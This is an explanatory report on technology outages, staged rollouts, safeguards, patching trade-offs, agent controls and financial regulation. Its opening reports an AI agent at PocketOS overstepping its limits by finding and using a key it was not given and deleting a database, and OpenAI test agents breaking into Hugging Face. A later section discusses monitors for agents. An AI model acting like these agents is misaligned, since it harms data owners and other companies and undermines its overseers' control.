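One of the clearest differences between failures and attacks is that a fault does not adapt, and agents weaken that difference. CrowdStrike's file had no means of finding another way into a computer that rejected it, but when PocketOS's agent met an obstacle, it searched for a key that nobody had given it for the task and used it. Railway's system received a valid key and a valid command, exactly as it would have from a thief with the same key.

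The incident still counts as a failure rather than an attack, because nobody wanted the data destroyed, and the agent did not hide what it had done or resist the repair. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face with no outside attacker directing them. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. That case is on the boundary between failure and attack, because the agents behaved as intruders although OpenAI had not intended them to attack the company.

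Who pays for such an event can depend on whether it is called a failure or an attack. Older cyber policies cover only security failures, and an insurer could argue that a company's own agent, using the company's own key, did not breach its security. The customer could reply that nobody had authorised the agent to use that key. System-failure cover would not clearly settle the matter either, because Railway's technology was carrying out a valid command when it deleted the disk, and so had not failed.

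## Ways to limit the damage, and their cost

Insurance pays for part of a loss after it happens. An operator can also keep the loss small by limiting how many machines a fault reaches, how long it runs, or how much it can do before someone stops it. Each of these controls takes time, requires equipment or leaves systems more exposed to attack, and several have failed when companies needed them.

### How long a test group has to run

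Whether the test group in a staged rollout reveals a fault depends on how often the fault strikes and on how many machine-hours the group runs. (Ten machines running for one hour make ten machine-hours.) If a fault strikes at random, once every M machine-hours on average, the chance of at least one failure in T machine-hours is:

1 − e^(−T/M)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. For a fault that strikes once per 10,000 machine-hours, the formula gives:

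| Test group | Machine-hours | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machines for an hour | 100 | 1% |
| 100 machines for a day | 2,400 | 21% |
| 1,000 machines for a day | 24,000 | 91% |

If the supplier then sends the change to a million machines, about 100 of them will fail every hour.

A failure in the test group helps only if someone connects it with the change. Suppose the machines already crash once per 2,000 machine-hours for other reasons. In 24,000 machine-hours, engineers would expect 12 ordinary crashes and two or three from the new fault. The ordinary number varies by three or four, so the total would not look unusual. 1,000 machines would have to run for nearly 19 days before the extra crashes stood out clearly from chance. Crash reports that name the part of the program that failed can make this wait much shorter, because a new kind of crash is noticeable even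 if it happens once.

A trial can't catch a fault if the condition that triggers it never arises in the test group, however long the trial runs. Adding machines can't make up for a shorter trial either. A trial on 24,000 machines for one hour at night produces as many machine-hours as a trial on 1,000 machines for a day, but it misses the morning peak. Microsoft's gateway defect of 2026 caused no trouble for more than three months, and few companies will hold back a change for that long.

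Releasing a change in stages also means that some customers must receive it first. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) explains that for Workers, its service for running customers' programs, the company now sends changes to free customers first and moves more slowly with the most critical customers. This order is reasonable because free customers usually have less to lose. But a charity with a free website then takes a risk on behalf of a bank, and free customers cannot test a feature that only paying customers use.

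### When the staging system fails

A system that releases updates in stages is itself software and can have defects. On 28 September 2020, Microsoft prepared an update for Azure Active Directory (Azure AD), the service that checks sign-ins to Microsoft 365 and to many other companies' programs. Microsoft normally released such changes in five stages over several days, starting with test machines that held no customer data. According to Microsoft's analysis, reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login* (2020), a hidden defect made the staging system misread the instructions about where to send the update, so it sent the update to all five stages at once. The sign-in service then crashed as it started up.

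Monitoring detected the problem within five minutes, and engineers knew the cause after 37 minutes. They started an automatic rollback, but it failed because the same defect had corrupted the records it relied on. They then changed the settings by hand, bypassing the staging system, and most customers could sign in again about three hours after the start. Before then, only 17% of sign-in attempts in the Americas had succeeded, and in Asia the share had fallen from 72% to 32% as the working day began. This was a common-cause failure because Microsoft's two protections, staging and rollback, depended on the same records.

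Azure Front Door, a Microsoft network with more than 200 sites, passes web traffic to customers' applications. It had two outages in October 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that Microsoft released new code for the network over two to three weeks, but sent customers' settings around the world in five to ten minutes. Both outages came from those settings, although Microsoft also released them in stages, with an automatic health check at each stage.

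On 7 October a defect turned one customer's settings into data that the network's servers could not handle. The protection system blocked the data, but two days later engineers bypassed that system while cleaning up the blocked data by hand. The data reached the next stage and crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa. CRN reported that Microsoft then tightened its procedures so that nobody would bypass the system again.

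On 29 October nobody bypassed it, but bad data still got through. The servers loaded the new settings and passed every health check. They crashed only later, when they cleared the old settings from memory, and by then the data had spread worldwide. The outage lasted more than eight hours. Alaska Airlines and the supermarket chain Kroger had problems, and the Scottish Parliament suspended voting.

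In 2020, Microsoft engineers could end an outage only by bypassing the system that releases changes in stages. Bypassing it on 9 October 2025 caused an outage. A company therefore needs a way around its safeguards but should use it only in emergencies. Microsoft now sends clean-up work through the same stages as any other change, which is sensible because such work can usually wait.

To prevent a repeat of the 29 October failure, Microsoft made its servers finish processing new settings before reporting success, so that this kind of fault shows within ten seconds. It also began spreading changes in more stages, with longer waits between them. As a result, customers could make no changes for a week, and afterwards each change, including any correction of a mistake, took about 45 minutes to spread. Microsoft expected to return to nearly the old speed after adding further safeguards in January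 2026.

### Keeping the last good configuration

A program that cannot use its new settings can keep using the old ones if it still has a good copy. Front Door saved a "last known good" copy after each completed rollout. On 29 October the rollout of bad settings completed, so they replaced the good copy. Microsoft has since made it easier to return to any earlier version. A stricter rule would treat settings as good only after they had run for a day, but a rollback would then also undo everything customers had changed during that day.

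On each crashed server, a master process controlled the processes that handled traffic, so they all stopped when it crashed. To restart, it had to reload hundreds of thousands of settings, which took about four and a half hours. Microsoft changed the design so that the other processes continue with the old settings if the master crashes.

It also planned to add a "Food Taster" to every server, a separate process that loads each new setting first and handles no customer traffic. If the Food Taster crashes, the master never receives that setting. An identical copy is better than a different one in this rare case, because the taster has to fail on whatever would crash the master. But it can reveal only faults that appear during loading, so it would miss a setting that causes trouble only under heavy traffic.

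Microsoft set up a separate Front Door fleet, running on day-old settings, for some of its own critical services. The delay protects them from any bad setting that causes visible damage elsewhere within a day. Old settings also carry a risk. If a company dismisses an employee and withdraws their access, a server running on yesterday's settings will still accept the employee's login.

### Smaller compartments

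If a company uses fault boundaries to divide its customers among ten separate copies of a service, a fault that stays inside one copy affects a tenth of those customers.

The main cost of splitting a service into separate pools is spare equipment. Suppose a service needs 100 servers and must keep running if any two fail. A single pool needs two spares. Ten separate pools of ten servers need two spares each, or 20 in all. Letting the pools borrow from each other could save money, but it would also let an overload spread from one pool to another, as happened at Microsoft in November 2026.

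Thousands of customers share the same machines at Front Door's sites, so giving each customer separate equipment is not feasible. Microsoft planned to divide the service into many small cells by June 2026 so that one customer's settings could not harm another's service.

Overlapping groups can make such divisions more effective. Suppose a company has eight servers and each customer uses two. If it arranges the servers in four fixed pairs, a customer whose settings crash both of its servers takes down a quarter of all customers. If it instead spreads customers evenly over all 28 possible pairs, only one customer in 28 loses both servers. Another 12 in 28 lose one and depend on the other, which must have enough spare capacity for the extra work. The arrangement fails if the system responds to the crash by moving the bad settings to healthy servers.

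Compartments do not help when an operator sends the same change to all of them at once, as Google did in June 2025. They work best as the stages of a rollout, where each compartment receives the change only after it has run well in the previous one.

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop ends an activity when some measure of it passes a limit. The most the owner can then lose is roughly:

limit + loss per minute × minutes the stop takes to act

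Suppose a purchasing program has a daily limit of $10,000, and a separate program checks the total every five minutes. If a fault makes the purchasing program spend $500 a minute, it can spend at most about $12,500 before the separate program stops it. The limit has to be connected to the program that acts, and Knight Capital's limit was not.

Stops also go off by mistake. If the check runs once a minute and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each time, it will stop the program wrongly about five times a year. If each false stop costs $20,000 in lost business, the yearly cost is about $105,000. That is worth paying to prevent a $5 million loss once every ten years, but not to prevent a $500,000 loss equally often. After a few false stops, owners may also raise the limit or switch the stop off, and lose some or all of its protection.

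### Manual fallback and a second supplier

When every automatic protection has failed, people have to take over by hand or switch to another route, and they need to have practised doing so. During an outage in October 2025, Microsoft switched some of its management portals to another route, and mismatched software then caused a second outage. Redmond Magazine (2025) argued that Microsoft could have avoided the second outage by testing the switch beforehand.

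During an outage, staff also need access to their tools, and customers need access to updates. In the Azure AD outage, many customers could not read Microsoft's updates because the pages required a sign-in, ZDNET noted. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in both of the company's late-2025 outages, its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup ways into 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on 7 April 2026. But each additional way in, and each additional person allowed to use it, gives attackers another target.

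Front Door customers cannot switch to a second Front Door, because it is a single global service. Microsoft describes how customers can prepare to redirect their traffic by hand in an emergency. The new route needs its own protection against attacks, or the customer will be exposed like the websites that bypassed Cloudflare in November 2025.

A second supplier can reduce downtime, but shared failures and failed switches limit the benefit. Suppose each supplier is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about half a minute a year. But suppose a fifth of the first supplier's outages also affect the second, because both depend on some third company, and switching to the second supplier works nine times out of ten in the other cases. The customer will then be without service for about two and a half hours a year, which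 is less than a third of the original downtime but nearly 300 times the half-minute.

Such shared dependencies can be hard to see in advance. During the Front Door outage, Net Friends, a technology company in North Carolina, discovered that its sales staff could not open HubSpot, another company's program, because they signed in to it through Microsoft. Using a second supplier also requires a second contract, staff who know both systems, and data kept up to date in both. This may be worth the money for an airline's booking system, but a small firm that loses its email can probably manage with a list of telephone numbers.

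### Patching quickly or carefully

All of these controls work better when changes arrive slowly, but security holes are a reason to make changes quickly. Once a supplier releases a patch, an attacker can compare the repaired program with the old one to find the hole, so customers at the end of a staged rollout are in more danger than before the release.

AI tools have made the problem harder by finding far more flaws. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 in its October 2026 update, up from about 170 a year earlier, Entrepreneur reported. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) puts the figures at 1,413 and 180. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

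Customers install these fixes together, so the number of installations has not grown eightfold, but each installation includes more fixes that could go wrong. If every fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important, an update with 170 fixes has a 1.7% chance of doing so, and one with 1,400 has a 13% chance.

Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of the company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of tests. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that patching too fast to test properly increases the risk of a failure, but that people should still install updates on their own phones and laptops promptly (Silverman, 2026, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*). Smith had an interest in presenting outages as a side effect of better security, since Microsoft had just had a very large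 outage. His advice to update promptly is still sound for individuals, who cannot test a patch and seldom need to.

The risk modeller CyberCube defends fast updates in *Five Lessons from the CrowdStrike Outage*. It points out that the organisations hit in July 2024 were generally doing the right thing by keeping automatic updates switched on. If the file had been a defence against an attack already under way, customers who waited to test it could have fared far worse.

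Whether a company should delay a patch to test it depends on how likely an attack through the flaw is. Suppose a successful attack would cost the company $20 million and a bad patch installed everywhere would cost it $5 million. If one patch in 1,000 is bad and a one-day trial catches 80% of the bad ones, the trial saves $4,000 on average. If the chance of a successful attack through the flaw is 1 in 100,000 a day, a day's delay costs an average of $200, and the company should run the trial. If criminals are already using the flaw and the chance is 1 in 500, the delay costs $40,000, and the company should patch at once. The delay costs as much as the trial saves when the chance is 1 in 5,000.

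Most flaws seem to be far below that point. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws published by mid-November 2026. By October, the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited flaws, out of more than 4,000 that the company had fixed, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Both counts of exploited flaws are too low because some attacks remain undiscovered, but the true numbers would have to be many times higher for every patch to be urgent. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a recount which found that the number of published flaws had doubled while the number that needed urgent patching had hardly grown.

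There is less time to install urgent security fixes than there used to be. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. When researchers publish a working example of an attack, 88% of the attacks that use it come within 48 hours, according to CrowdStrike.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adopted a sorting rule in June 2026. As Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) describes it, federal agencies must ask four questions about a flaw:

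- Is the affected system connected to the internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- Would it give them control of the system?

If at least three of the answers are yes, the agency has three days to patch, down from the previously usual two to three weeks. At one agency, the three-day deadline applied to 1% of flaws, and more than 60% could wait for the next regular update. Three days is enough time to test a patch on 1,000 machines for a day.

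Tod Beardsley, who once ran CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline. His doubt seems justified. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on that list in 2025, and took a median of 43 days to do so. A one-day trial adds little danger for an organisation that takes 43 days, and starting sooner would improve its security much more than skipping the trial.

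Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 shows how an urgent repair can cause harm indirectly. The repair was a response to a security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. To inspect longer requests for signs of an attack, Cloudflare's engineers increased the amount of each request that their filter held in memory, and they released this change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so the engineers switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds.

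Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers had often used this off switch on other rules, but never on a rule of this type. The program correctly skipped the rule, but a mistake that had been in the code for years made it look for the result the rule would have produced. There was none, so many websites returned errors.

The fault came from a side task, and the urgent change itself did no harm. People tend to think changes like the side task are too minor to need a trial. After its November outage, Cloudflare had decided to roll out such changes in stages, but it had not finished the work.

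The fast system did let engineers undo the change in only about a minute once they had found the cause. A company that slows down its releases should therefore keep a faster way to return to a version that has already run well. Cloudflare now stages most of its own configuration changes, having concluded that changing the whole network almost instantly is often useful but "rarely necessary".

### Controls for AI agents

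An agent's mistakes can do little damage if its actions are easy to undo. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, by researchers from universities, non-profits and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, proposes judging agents by the stakes of their actions, how reversible those actions are, and what the agents' design allows them to do. It lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible.

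Companies can make some of these actions reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent would have reduced the loss at PocketOS to a short interruption. The delay uses storage space, and it protects only those who notice in time. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the data will be gone by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the office opens. A week's delay would be safer for a business that closes at weekends. Sent messages are harder to recall, so a company might hold an agent's emails for an hour before sending them, or require a person to approve them.

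A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It would have helped at Knight Capital, where the damage came from millions of small trades, but not at PocketOS, where the agent needed only one command. If an agent can delete things, the company should limit the amount of data deleted as well as the number of commands, for example by requiring a person's approval to delete more than 1% of the records in an hour. A spending limit restricts how much money an agent can spend, and a limit based on free warehouse space would have stopped the drinks maker's system from ordering more cans than it could store.

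Customers can protect themselves from a sudden change in a model's behaviour by choosing a fixed version. However, they then miss improvements, and when the developer retires that version, everyone using it must switch by the same date. A fixed version also doesn't protect against faults in the servers and software around the model, where Anthropic's 2025 bugs arose.

Customers can test a new version on a few low-risk tasks first, but they are unlikely to catch rare mistakes this way. If a version makes a destructive mistake in one task out of 100,000, it takes about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A company that gives its agent 50 tasks each working day would need 24 years to run that many. A developer whose customers run a million tasks a day could send 1% of them to the new version and reach that number in a month. Staged rollout is therefore mainly the developer's job,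 and it requires a way to recognise mistakes without relying on the agent's own report.

Partnership on AI recommends real-time failure detection, in which an automated monitor watches an agent and either stops it or alerts a person when something goes wrong. The monitor can cost about as much to run as the agent. It can also overwhelm people with false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one is a serious mistake. A monitor that catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and staff will soon stop reading them. If the monitor checks only irreversible actions, say 200 a day, it will raise about two false alarms a day, few enough for a person to investigate properly.

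This supports the group's advice to focus on irreversible, high-stakes actions. But the group argues mostly by analogy with older safety-critical industries, which is weaker evidence than a trial with agents would be.

An ordinary program is a better check for many dangers than a second AI model, because even a model from another company may make the same mistakes as the agent. The program can compare the number of records before and after a task, refuse any command that names the live database, or restore last night's backup on a spare machine to test whether the backup works. These checks cost little to run and do not misread instructions, but they cover only the dangers someone has anticipated.

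Cloudflare uses AI reviewers to enforce its new programming rules, one of which forbids the instruction that crashed its traffic program in November 2025. A simple text search could enforce that rule. An AI reviewer is more useful for broader rules, such as the one requiring programs to check the state of other services before relying on them.

### Rules that apply whatever the cause

Regulators can require such controls even where customers bear most of the loss, but rules such as CISA's directive cover only attacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, also covers technology failures.

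Under DORA, financial firms must test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before signing a contract for an important function, they must consider whether it would make them too dependent on one supplier, and they need a plan for leaving the supplier. A written plan is easier to produce than a working alternative, so regulators would learn more by asking a bank to demonstrate that it can switch than by reading its plan.

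DORA also lets European authorities oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. The authorities can demand information, inspect suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for at most six months. For a company with sales of $400 billion a year, that is up to about $11 million a day. The penalty is for refusing to cooperate, not for having an outage. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to stop using a supplier, but this threat is weakest against the largest suppliers, because the banks would have no other supplier to switch to.

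Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect in the same month. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then meet requirements set by the Bank of England and the financial regulators, including on how it manages changes, maps its own dependencies, tests its services and reports incidents. The requirement on managing changes is the most relevant to outages like CrowdStrike's.

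Both regimes apply only to finance. A bank that relies on an AI model through an outside supplier has to manage that dependency like any other important technology contract. PocketOS and the car rental firms that lost their bookings had no such duty.
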